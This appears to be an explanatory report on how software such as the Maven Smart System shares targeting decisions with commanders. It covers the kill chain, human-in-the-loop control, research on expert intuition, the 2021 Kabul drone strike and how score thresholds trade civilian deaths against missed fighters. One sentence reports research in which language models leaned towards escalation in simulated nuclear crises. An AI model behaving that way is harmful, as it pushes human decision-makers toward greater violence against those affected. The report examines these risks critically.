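# Human Judgement and Machine Logic in Military Decisions

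## Which military decisions are shared with machines

Armed forces use software in many of the decisions that lead to the use of force. Programs search satellite pictures and intercepted messages, mark objects that may be military targets, rank them, and propose weapons to strike them. A few weapons attack on their own once someone has switched them on. A person usually remains formally in charge, and the makers of the software describe it as an aid to that person.

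*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. These systems sort information, nominate targets or propose actions for a person to accept or reject. Early ones used hand-made decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and their use has grown very fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits one of the newer systems, Maven, with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That was during the 2026 war with Iran, in which a strike hit a school in Minab.

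### The kill chain

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. It has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first four terms go back to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

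Strictly, the six steps belong to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to go into a plan. Military doctrine and The Lightning Press' commercial handbook *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* both use this term. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners have scheduled in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating dynamic targeting with mobile targets and deliberate targeting with fixed ones. A bridge can become urgent overnight, and a convoy with a known timetable can go into next week's plan. Both kinds of targeting involve much of the same work.

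Analysts spotted possible targets by watching drone video and reading reports, but there came to be more material than they could handle. Detection software now scans the same video and marks what looks like a vehicle or a person. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) gives an example that draws on Katrina Manson's book about the Maven programme. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, with most of their surveillance trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore an arm off a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle,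 but the commander had to judge what it was doing there.

Fixing a target means establishing exactly what and where it is. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification at this step for dynamic targeting. An analyst would compare an image with reference pictures and look for a second source, perhaps an intercepted call. Software can now suggest a category for the object and overlay several sources on one map. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes more ambitious systems that use a person's contacts to predict whether that person has links to a terrorist organisation, or how senior he or she is. These systems have to infer membership because a camera can't detect it the way it can detect the shape of a tank.

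Tracking keeps the target in view while others decide. Operators used to steer a camera by hand and pass the target from one aircraft to the next. Computer-vision models can now follow an object through a stream of images, and analysts can combine these tracks into a "pattern of life", a record of someone's habitual movements. Palantir, the American company that develops Maven's platform, also advertises a related product, MetaConstellation, that automatically alerts users when incoming data satisfy a rule they have written.

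At the "target" step, staff decide whether to strike, with what weapon, and at what risk to people nearby. Officers have done this with maps, tables and a lawyer's advice. Software can now rank possible targets, pair each with an available aircraft and munition, and estimate the damage around the point of impact. The gain in speed is large, if Maven's own figures are sound. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that then oversaw Maven, said it could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. According to the same article, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps achieved output comparable to that of a 2,000-person cell during the Iraq war. Neither figure measures how many of the recommendations were correct.

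Engaging is the attack itself. A pilot or gunner traditionally releases the weapon, and still does where software only advises. Some drones can complete the last stretch of an attack after losing contact with their operator, which Wood and colleagues discuss as "last mile targeting". During assessment, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to judge whether it had the intended effect. Detection software could in principle help here too, though Palantir and Pentagon officials talk mostly about the earlier steps.

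### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system may run very similar software, but it shows a proposal on a screen instead of attacking. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent years discussing autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think this focus has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover support systems.

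A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead only when they are on the loop. A tired or overloaded operator therefore causes missed shots when in the loop and unwanted shots when on it. An autonomous weapon can have a human on the loop, since it needs no human intervention to attack. Support systems, as their makers present them, keep a human in the loop.

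Both phrases describe the end of the kill chain. They leave open who or what did the finding and the ranking.

### What approval leaves out

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that support systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their invented example, analysts ask a system to identify and prioritise targets in an area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and posts by civilians who have noticed troop movements. It then produces a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and a damage estimate for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of the harm. The commander, with a military lawyer, then weighs the chance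 of the target escaping against the added danger to civilians.

That last weighing is a real decision, but the commander is weighing two numbers produced by the system, about a target it ranked near the top of a list. Suppose the area held 400 vehicles, the software flagged 12 and the officer approved three. The officer can catch a mistake among the 12, but nobody has made a decision about the other 388, and an officer who sees only the list cannot tell whether any of them was more important.

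Junior analysts and staff officers decided what reached the general's desk long before computers did, and people still regarded the order as the general's. But a commander can ask an analyst why a building is on the list and get an answer about that building, while a system may offer only a score. The pace has also changed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of about one every three minutes. This average does not show how long any officer spent on any target, because many teams worked at once and may have prepared some targets well beforehand, but it does show why a signature alone is poor evidence of careful thought.

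Human judgement means deciding what matters, what a situation means and what to do about it when the facts and rules do not settle the question. System logic is the way an automated system turns data into an output, using rules, learned statistical patterns, scores and thresholds that someone fixed before the case arose. A threshold is the score above which a system flags a case. In Barisha, detecting a vehicle was a matter of system logic, but deciding that a vehicle near a raid was hostile called for judgement. An officer who approves every entry above a certain score without looking further exercises very little judgement.

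The software also reflects human choices, as Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Developers choose the data and decide what will count as a threat. A model trained on data without people who walk with a stick or an unusual gait may flag a disabled civilian as a threat. The system's output in turn influences what the user notices and trusts. Greipl therefore looks for human control at every stage, from the decision to buy a system to the review after its use. How much of a decision was human then depends on the person who approved it and on others, some of whom never saw the target.

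### "AI" is too broad a word

Wood and colleagues want writers to avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible, because it lumps together machines with different faults. Even within the kill chain, the machines vary widely.

Many air-defence systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that such rule-based software always gives the same output for the same input. They exclude it from their definition of AI, while other people use the term for almost any automation. An image classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled pictures and assigns new ones to a category. It can fail on an object unlike anything in its training set, and engineers may be unable to trace the error to a particular rule. A data-fusion platform joins records from many sources, so an outdated entry can make its output misleading even if every classifier feeding it works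 well. Language models draft briefings and answer questions in plain English, but they can write fluent sentences that are false.

Claims about one kind of system often fail for another. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which language models leaned towards escalation in simulated nuclear crises. This is a reason to worry about a model that drafts options for a commander, but it isn't evidence about a radar-guided interceptor, which may behave predictably even if the language model doesn't. But Wood and colleagues list automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as a problem for both old and new support systems, which makes sense because the bias is in the user. They also concede that whether a system's use is acceptable rarely depends on the system alone. For example, the same classifier can sort photographs of empty desert or of a crowded street.

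### Maven as a type case

The Maven Smart System combines several of these technologies in one display. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label drone imagery by machine. Google, the first technology partner, left in 2018 after protests by its staff, and Palantir replaced it. Shabibi divides the project into detection algorithms, which several contractors helped train on drone and satellite footage, and a single display that brings the feeds together. This display is the Maven Smart System. The government owns it, according to Terrill, and Palantir develops it.

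Tom's Hardware, describing Palantir's demonstrations, reports that the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A recommender proposes which aircraft or other weapon, and which munition, to use against each target. The platform also processes about six million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in Terrill's article. A Reuters report, published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), adds that the software has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Maven therefore includes more than one kind of AI, and a claim about its accuracy means little unless it specifies the component.

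Analysts and commanders act on what the screen shows. In the same Reuters report, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This claim concerns formal authority, and it is compatible with what Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue about who shaped the list.

Maven has moved from experiment to standard equipment in about two years. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five of the US military's combatant commands. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of September, which brings stable long-term funding, and moved its oversight to the Pentagon's AI office. Harper quotes a senior official who put the number of users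 at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves.

Maven's uses have widened too. Stanley told reporters that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. It now supports functions including logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. The same platform can therefore produce a mistaken supply forecast or a mistaken target, and these errors have very different consequences.

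NATO allies disagree about using Palantir's Maven. NATO bought a version for its European command in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, but Germany and France have kept it out of their own forces, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. The head of Germany's cyber command objected to giving a private firm's employees access to a national military database. Palantir replies that customers keep full operational control and that neither the company nor Washington can switch the system off remotely. Poland has since signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

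Sharing military decisions with machines raises three questions. How does the way a commander reaches a decision differ from the way software produces an output? Is the software only a tool, so that people make the whole decision, or does the machine make part of it? Who is responsible when a strike that involved databases, models and several officers kills the wrong people?

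## How commanders reach a judgement

Military academies teach a formal method for making decisions, in which a staff prepares several plans and compares them. Experienced commanders under pressure often decide more quickly by recognising the kind of situation they are in, thinking of one course of action, and taking it unless they can see why it would fail. Both methods depend on understanding the situation correctly. People can badly misjudge a situation without being misled by software, as an American drone team did in Kabul in August 2021.

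### Recognition-primed decisions

In 1985 a US Army research institute paid a team led by the psychologist Gary Klein to study how experts decide when they have almost no time. The team chose fire officers, who regularly make such decisions with lives at stake. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The team identified 156 points in these accounts at which the officer could have acted differently. At each point they first looked for evidence that the officer had deliberately compared options, and considered other explanations only if they found none.

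At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew and responded in the usual way. They compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points. Nearly half of those cases came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week. The local officers had never dealt with anything like it and discussed it in groups. About 78% of all the decisions took less than a minute, and many officers did not feel that they had made a decision.

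Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The officer notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the feel of a roof underfoot, and they match a pattern he has built up from hundreds of earlier fires. The pattern gives him an idea of what is causing the trouble, an expectation of what will happen next, and a usual response. He then imagines carrying out that response at this scene. If it works in his imagination, he orders it; if it nearly works, he adjusts it; and if it fails, he turns to the next most typical response. If events later contradict his expectations, that is a sign he has recognised the wrong pattern.

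One officer arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign, with two of his crew holding her arms and legs. The usual equipment was a harness that snaps on from the front. He pictured his crew turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger all three of them, and dropped the idea. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of another way to use it that was simple enough. Then he remembered that the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders buckle from behind, and he ordered one. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options.

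The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The officer realised afterwards that an ordinary rope tied to her wrists would have been better, but it hadn't occurred to him. The method finds an option that seems good enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", and it can miss a better one.

The study relies on what officers remembered, in a few cases more than five years later, and people are not always good at reporting how they think. The researchers often had to infer the alternatives, and they did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They also described how the officers decided without measuring whether they decided well. The study is therefore good evidence that experts often act on a single option, but much weaker evidence that they should. According to a later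 review by Klein and Daniel Kahneman, researchers have found the same pattern in military command and control.

### Staff planning

In the US Army's seven-step formal planning process, the staff receives a mission, analyses it, and develops several courses of action. It then plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results, asks the commander to approve one, and writes the orders. Staffs often make the comparison in a table, with the courses of action down one side and the criteria across the top.

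Suppose a brigade has to take a town, and its staff scores each plan from 1 to 3 on speed, its own losses and harm to civilians, with 3 the best. A direct attack scores 3, 1 and 1. An attack from the flank scores 2 on everything. If losses and civilians each count twice as much as speed, the direct attack gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and the flank attack gets 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. But if a garrison in the town will run out of water tomorrow, the commander may decide that speed should count five times as much as it did. The direct attack then scores higher, with 19 points to 18. The right weights can't be worked out from the scores, so the commander has to judge how much each factor matters before the staff can total the points.

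Officers also have to think of plans before they can compare them. Klein and colleagues complain that standard research on decisions explains how people evaluate options but leaves the origin of those options "something of a mystery". Officers probably come up with many plans by recognising familiar kinds of situation, so a staff can carefully compare three plans that all rest on the same misreading of the enemy.

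Comparison still has advantages when there is time for it. A junior officer without many patterns to draw on can follow the steps, and other people can inspect the reasoning and object to it. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments in which training in analytical methods improved people's choices when they had enough time, but not under time limits. A headquarters planning next month's offensive therefore has more reason to compare options than a platoon leader under fire.

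### Explaining surprising evidence

Recognition gets harder when the evidence doesn't fit. A fire officer at a plastics factory aimed his hoses where smoke was coming out. If the water had been hitting the seat of the fire, the smoke would have turned whitish within a minute. It stayed dark, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Then his men reported that part of the roof felt spongy. He went up and felt it himself, concluded that the fire was larger than he had thought and probably right beneath them, and ordered everyone off.

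Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A person observes something surprising, finds a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising, checks whether any rival hypothesis explains it as well, and provisionally accepts the best one. The conclusion can be false even if every observation is correct. Deduction, by contrast, guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true. Induction extends a pattern from past cases to new ones, so it helps less when something happens that those cases do not cover.

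Abduction usually relies on causal knowledge, which is knowledge of what produces what and what an intervention would change. At a house fire, another officer sent his crew in through the front because he wanted to drive the flames out of the house. Spraying water through the back windows might have been faster and would also have followed the rule to hit the seat of the fire, but it would have driven the flames further in.

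Writers on command think war needs this kind of reasoning more than most activities do, because the enemy hides what he is doing and plants false evidence. A withdrawing column may be beaten or may be luring its pursuers into an ambush, and the two explanations call for opposite orders. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in ground combat, gives the example of a child crouching by the road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers have to infer which from the child's behaviour and everything else they know about the street. Christopher Denzel has argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that operational art, which links separate battles into a campaign, also depends on causal reasoning under uncertainty. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability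 to grasp a situation at a glance, and Klein and colleagues see the fire officers they studied as an example of it.

An inference to the best explanation is only as good as the explanations the team has considered. If nobody thinks of the true one, more evidence may make the team surer of a false one.

### Practical wisdom

A commander can understand a situation perfectly and still have to decide what would be right. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote of an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because of the trousers. He saw a reason not to kill the man that the rules of war don't include.

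Aristotle used the term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to notice which features of a case matter morally, including those no rule covers, and to settle conflicts between rules or between virtues. Courage and mercy may require different actions, for example, and neither virtue determines which should take priority. Wood and Rebera (2026) apply this idea to targeting in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that a system may correctly identify enemy soldiers whom a force can lawfully attack but miss the facts that bear on whether the force should attack them.

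They add that if anyone could write these abilities down as rules, engineers could put them into the software. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because an image classifier also learns distinctions that nobody can write down. Their better argument is that the list of things that might matter is endless, so no one could train a system on all of them.

Practical wisdom comes from practice, which is why some officers worry about losing it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, follow Aristotle in arguing that people become just by doing just acts. They conclude that a commander who habitually defers to software will gradually lose the ability to judge without it, even if the software is accurate. They also think that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool is imprudent. Their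 prediction about lost judgement is plausible and could be tested, but it is based on Aristotle's account of habit, and they have no measurements of officers before and after using such systems.

Practical wisdom and prejudice can feel the same to the person making the judgement. An officer who says he simply saw that a man was dangerous may be drawing on years of experience, or he may be reacting to the man's clothes. Philosophers who praise practical wisdom usually describe a person who already has it, which is little help to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular officer.

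### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein spent his career studying experts who got things right, while Kahneman spent his studying systematic errors in human judgement, a field he helped found. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings up a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Intuition therefore deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that are regularly connected with what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn the connection through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can tell that a premature baby is developing an infection before the blood test comes back, because infection has early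 signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Specialists who make long-term political forecasts do no better than ordinary newspaper readers, because the events are too complex for anyone to learn reliable cues.

Confidence is no substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein explain that people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, whether or not it is good.

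Kahneman and Klein list warfare and poker as activities that are uncertain but still have regular cues, so better moves reliably improve the odds. This seems too broad, since war includes very different tasks. They themselves say that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning the same person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another.

Air defence meets the conditions fairly well. Aircraft and missiles obey physics, so speed, height and course are informative. Crews can practise on hundreds of simulated raids and learn the result of each one within minutes. But they learn the cues that designers put into the simulator, and if most of the simulated contacts are hostile, they may learn to expect hostility. Real attacks are rare, and crews get little practice at telling an attacker from a lost airliner. A crew can be very good at handling a radar track but have little basis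 for judging what the pilot intends. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the most advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

Counter-insurgency meets both conditions less well. Insurgents dress like civilians and change their habits once they learn what soldiers look for, so a useful cue may stop working within months. Feedback is also poor. If bombings stop after a patrol detains a man, he may have been the bomber, or the bombers may have moved away. Sometimes the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A force that counts everyone it kills as an enemy fighter has a similar problem, since its records will show that it was right whoever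 it kills. Still, soldiers who walk the same street every day for months can learn what a normal morning looks like, and may have good reason to worry when it looks different.

The review also cites earlier research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether their experienced members perform well. He put photo interpreters in the good group and intelligence analysts in the poor one. Applied to the kill chain, this suggests that people get better at recognising a vehicle in an image than at working out what its driver is up to.

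High command meets the conditions least. A general may plan two or three major campaigns in a lifetime, each against a different enemy, and the results arrive years later and also depend on luck and other people's decisions. Commanders can learn to judge short-term matters, such as how fast a division can move along a bad road. Predicting whether an invasion will make a government surrender is much more like the political forecasts at which specialists failed. A commander's feeling of certainty about such a question is very weak evidence, so it is worth taking the time to compare plans, with someone assigned to argue against each one.

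### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed at least 182 people at Kabul airport, 13 of them American service members. The drone team expected another attack, and its intelligence pointed to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Three days after the bombing, the team began following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Azmat Khan, one of the New York Times reporters who reconstructed the drone video, said in an interview in Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022) that it showed a man doing his job.

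The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). He drove around the city, made stops and loaded containers into the car. The containers held water, Common Dreams reported, but the Americans took them for explosives. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car. It killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to the advocacy group CIVIC.

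The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes statements showing that officials involved in the strike heard within about 20 minutes that it might have hit civilians. A few hours later, analysts had reviewed the video frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, nevertheless called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed someone who helped the Islamic State. The military admitted its mistake in mid-September, after reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

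Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led a review of the Kabul drone strike, and his team interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him as blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as fitting too. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as calling the failure "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

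A calculation shows how confirmation bias can turn weak evidence into strong suspicion. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a driver is an attacker. Over the day she sees six things, such as a stop at a building or a heavy container, and judges each to be twice as likely if the driver is an attacker than if he is not. Six doublings multiply the odds by 64, which gives 64 to 20, or a probability of about 76%. But an aid worker delivering water also stops at buildings and carries heavy containers. If each observation is just as likely from an innocent driver, the odds should stay at 1 to 20, a probability of less than 5%.

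In Klein's terms, the team matched Ahmadi to a pattern and then formed expectations that almost any working driver would have met. At the plastics factory, the officer knew he was wrong after a minute of dark smoke, because his theory predicted white smoke. The theory that Ahmadi was a bomber seems to have made no comparable prediction that an ordinary day's work could prove wrong. Kahneman and Klein warn that evidence that is both repetitive and flimsy produces too much confidence, and eight hours of video of a man running errands is a good example.

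The best chance to stop the strike came two minutes before the launch, when the video showed a child in the courtyard, but nobody noticed. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, according to CBS News. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that he stressed he'd had weeks to study data the team had to digest in hours. This is a fair point about blame, but it is less comforting about the method, since future teams will also have only hours.

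JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. He also told reporters not to generalise from what he considered a unique case. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that his findings are too narrow and that his account raises questions about how the whole drone programme identifies its targets. The pressure after the airport bombing was unusual, but it is not unusual to infer a stranger's intentions from pictures of his car. Because the full report is classified, outsiders cannot check how much of the error was specific to that day.

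Public accounts of the strike do not describe any software that nominated Ahmadi as a target. The military used technology to capture images and fire the missile, but people interpreted the images.

### Do critics of autonomous weapons idealise people?

Cases like this one support Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, who argues in "The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons" (2023) that critics of these weapons compare them with a human soldier who hardly exists. The critics say that only humans have morality, suffer, take risks and can kill with dignity. In response, Heller lists many ways real people misjudge, including confirmation bias, overconfidence, stereotyping and neglect of base rates, and cites evidence that training does little to correct them. Fear and anger make judgement worse in combat. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the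 solution" when it comes to obeying the laws of war.

Heller also rejects the complaint that a machine should never decide to kill. On his view the machine doesn't decide anything, because a human programmer has determined what kinds of people and objects it will attack. He thinks some legal duties are simpler than critics suppose. Recognising a combatant or a surrender, he writes, involves "little more than object recognition". Heller thinks the worst defect of an objection on principle is that it would ban autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians.

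Schwarz and Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, published a reply in the same journal. They argue that the critics' case does not depend on humans behaving well. People wrote the laws of war for flawed people, they say, and these laws assume that whoever kills understands what it means to end a life. In their view, even a soldier who fires wrongly has that understanding and can answer for what he did, while a machine does not know that it has killed anyone. They also dispute that programming a weapon amounts to deciding whom it kills, since Heller himself accepts that no one can know in advance every target it will engage.

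Schwarz and Renic also object that Heller unfairly compares humans as they behave in war with machines as their makers advertise them. He cites a company's own figure of 94.78% accuracy to support the claim that software recognises objects as well as people do. His evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones is a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic reply that battlefields are full of smoke, rubble, camouflage and deception, and that a system trained on tidy data may fail there. They also point out that people stay involved in ways that can make them perform worse, as when an operator has to approve up to 80 targets an hour.

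Heller is right that the presence of a human guarantees very little. In Kabul, many people had a day of video and were under no enemy fire, and they still killed ten civilians. In a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos's radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all put the enemy in the same place, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that human judgement can fail, and he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he still opposes letting it make the decision in close combat.

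A list of human failings can't show that machines do better. Heller would need to compare humans and machines on the same cases under realistic conditions, and a product brochure doesn't provide that comparison. Schwarz and Renic are right to call confidence in the machines' superiority "an article of faith", though their own prediction that autonomous weapons will make war more brutal is also unproven. Better image recognition could weaken their technical objections, but their objection on principle would remain even if the machine never misidentified anyone, because it depends on whether killing requires someone who understands what killing is.

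## How automated systems reach an output

A commander can learn little from an accuracy figure, such as the 94.78% that Heller cites, without knowing how the software reaches an answer. A targeting system typically reduces each person or object to a set of measurements, calculates a score from them, and flags any case that scores above a threshold. The same system can produce a mostly correct list of flagged cases in one city and a mostly wrong list in another, with almost the same accuracy figure in both.

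### From data to a ranked list

Suppose an army is looking for members of an armed group in a city of 100,000 people, and has phone records, location data and intercepted messages. Engineers turn this data into a table with one row for each resident. The row lists the resident's features, which are facts recorded in the same form for everyone, such as whether the person shares a chat group with a known member or how often they change phones.

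The software then compares people whom the army already believes to be members with everyone else. Suppose it finds that sharing a chat group with a known member is ten times as common among members, changing phones often is three times as common, and changing address often is twice as common. If 1 resident in 100 belongs to the group, the odds that a random resident is a member are 1 to 99. For a man with all three features, the software multiplies those odds by 10 × 3 × 2 = 60, which gives 60 to 99, or a probability of about 38%.

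Real systems use many more features and more complicated formulas. This simple formula is right only if the features are independent, and often they aren't. For example, a man who flees his house may lose his phone on the same day, and the formula then counts one event twice.

Once it has a score for everyone, the software sorts the residents from highest to lowest and flags those above the threshold. This man is on the list if the threshold is 35%, but not if it is 50%. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (people the system flags wrongly) but more false negatives (people it should have flagged and didn't). *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes the same trade-off in facial recognition, which also returns a probability and never a definite yes or no.

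A score from 1 to 100 only ranks people unless engineers have checked that it matches a probability. For example, about 38% of the people with a score of 38 should actually be members.

### How a threshold weighs one error against another

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a person is a fighter. If the army flags him, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, since he may be a civilian. If it leaves him off the list, the expected cost is p × C_FN, since he may be a fighter. Flagging him has the lower expected cost when

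p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If killing a civilian and missing a fighter are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. If missing a fighter is three times as bad, it falls to 25%, and a man with a 38% probability of being a fighter goes on the list.

The formula can also be used to find the weights that a given threshold implies. A threshold of 80% makes sense only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. An engineer who picked 80% because it was a round number still gave civilians and fighters these relative weights before any operator saw a case. Even people who reject putting lives on one scale can use the formula this way, though it can't show which weights are right.

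The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the system flags someone. Suppose again that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, and that analysts catch nine out of ten civilians on the list without rejecting any fighters. A false alarm then leads to a death only one time in ten, so its expected harm is 0.9 times that of a miss, and the right threshold falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. If the army drops the analysts' check to save time, the threshold should go back up to 90%. If nobody raises it, the army is acting as though killing a civilian were slightly less bad than missing a fighter, although no one may have decided that.

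### Rules, classifiers and language models

Some weapons don't use a learned score. An anti-radiation missile, which attacks radar stations and jammers, generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view. It usually cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a missile that hits a civilian transmitter is still reliable, because it did what anyone who knew the rule would have predicted, and that the fault lies with whoever fired it in an area with both kinds of transmitter. This is fair if the user knew the rule and knew who was transmitting nearby. Hand-written rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, but an engineer can find the faulty rule and rewrite it.

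During training, an image classifier adjusts a very large number of internal values until its answers match the labels on the pictures. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional human rights commission that such statistical systems can give substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in the input. A bit of mud or an unusual shadow may be enough to change the classifier's answer.

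The number of training examples is a poor measure of this danger. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals about four to nine hours of footage at ordinary playback speeds. The comparison is a little unfair, since the engineers probably chose varied stills, while neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical. A buyer would still need to know how many of the frames show tanks in snow, in smoke or under netting.

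Language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they build an answer piece by piece from likely continuations. This process doesn't guarantee that a sentence matches its source. If an intercepted message suggests that a convoy "may have left", a model could write in its summary that the convoy has left, and the officer reading it would have no confidence score to warn him. He might also get a different summary if he asked again, because these models often choose at random among likely continuations. Such mistakes are easier to find if the summary links to the original messages and someone checks them.

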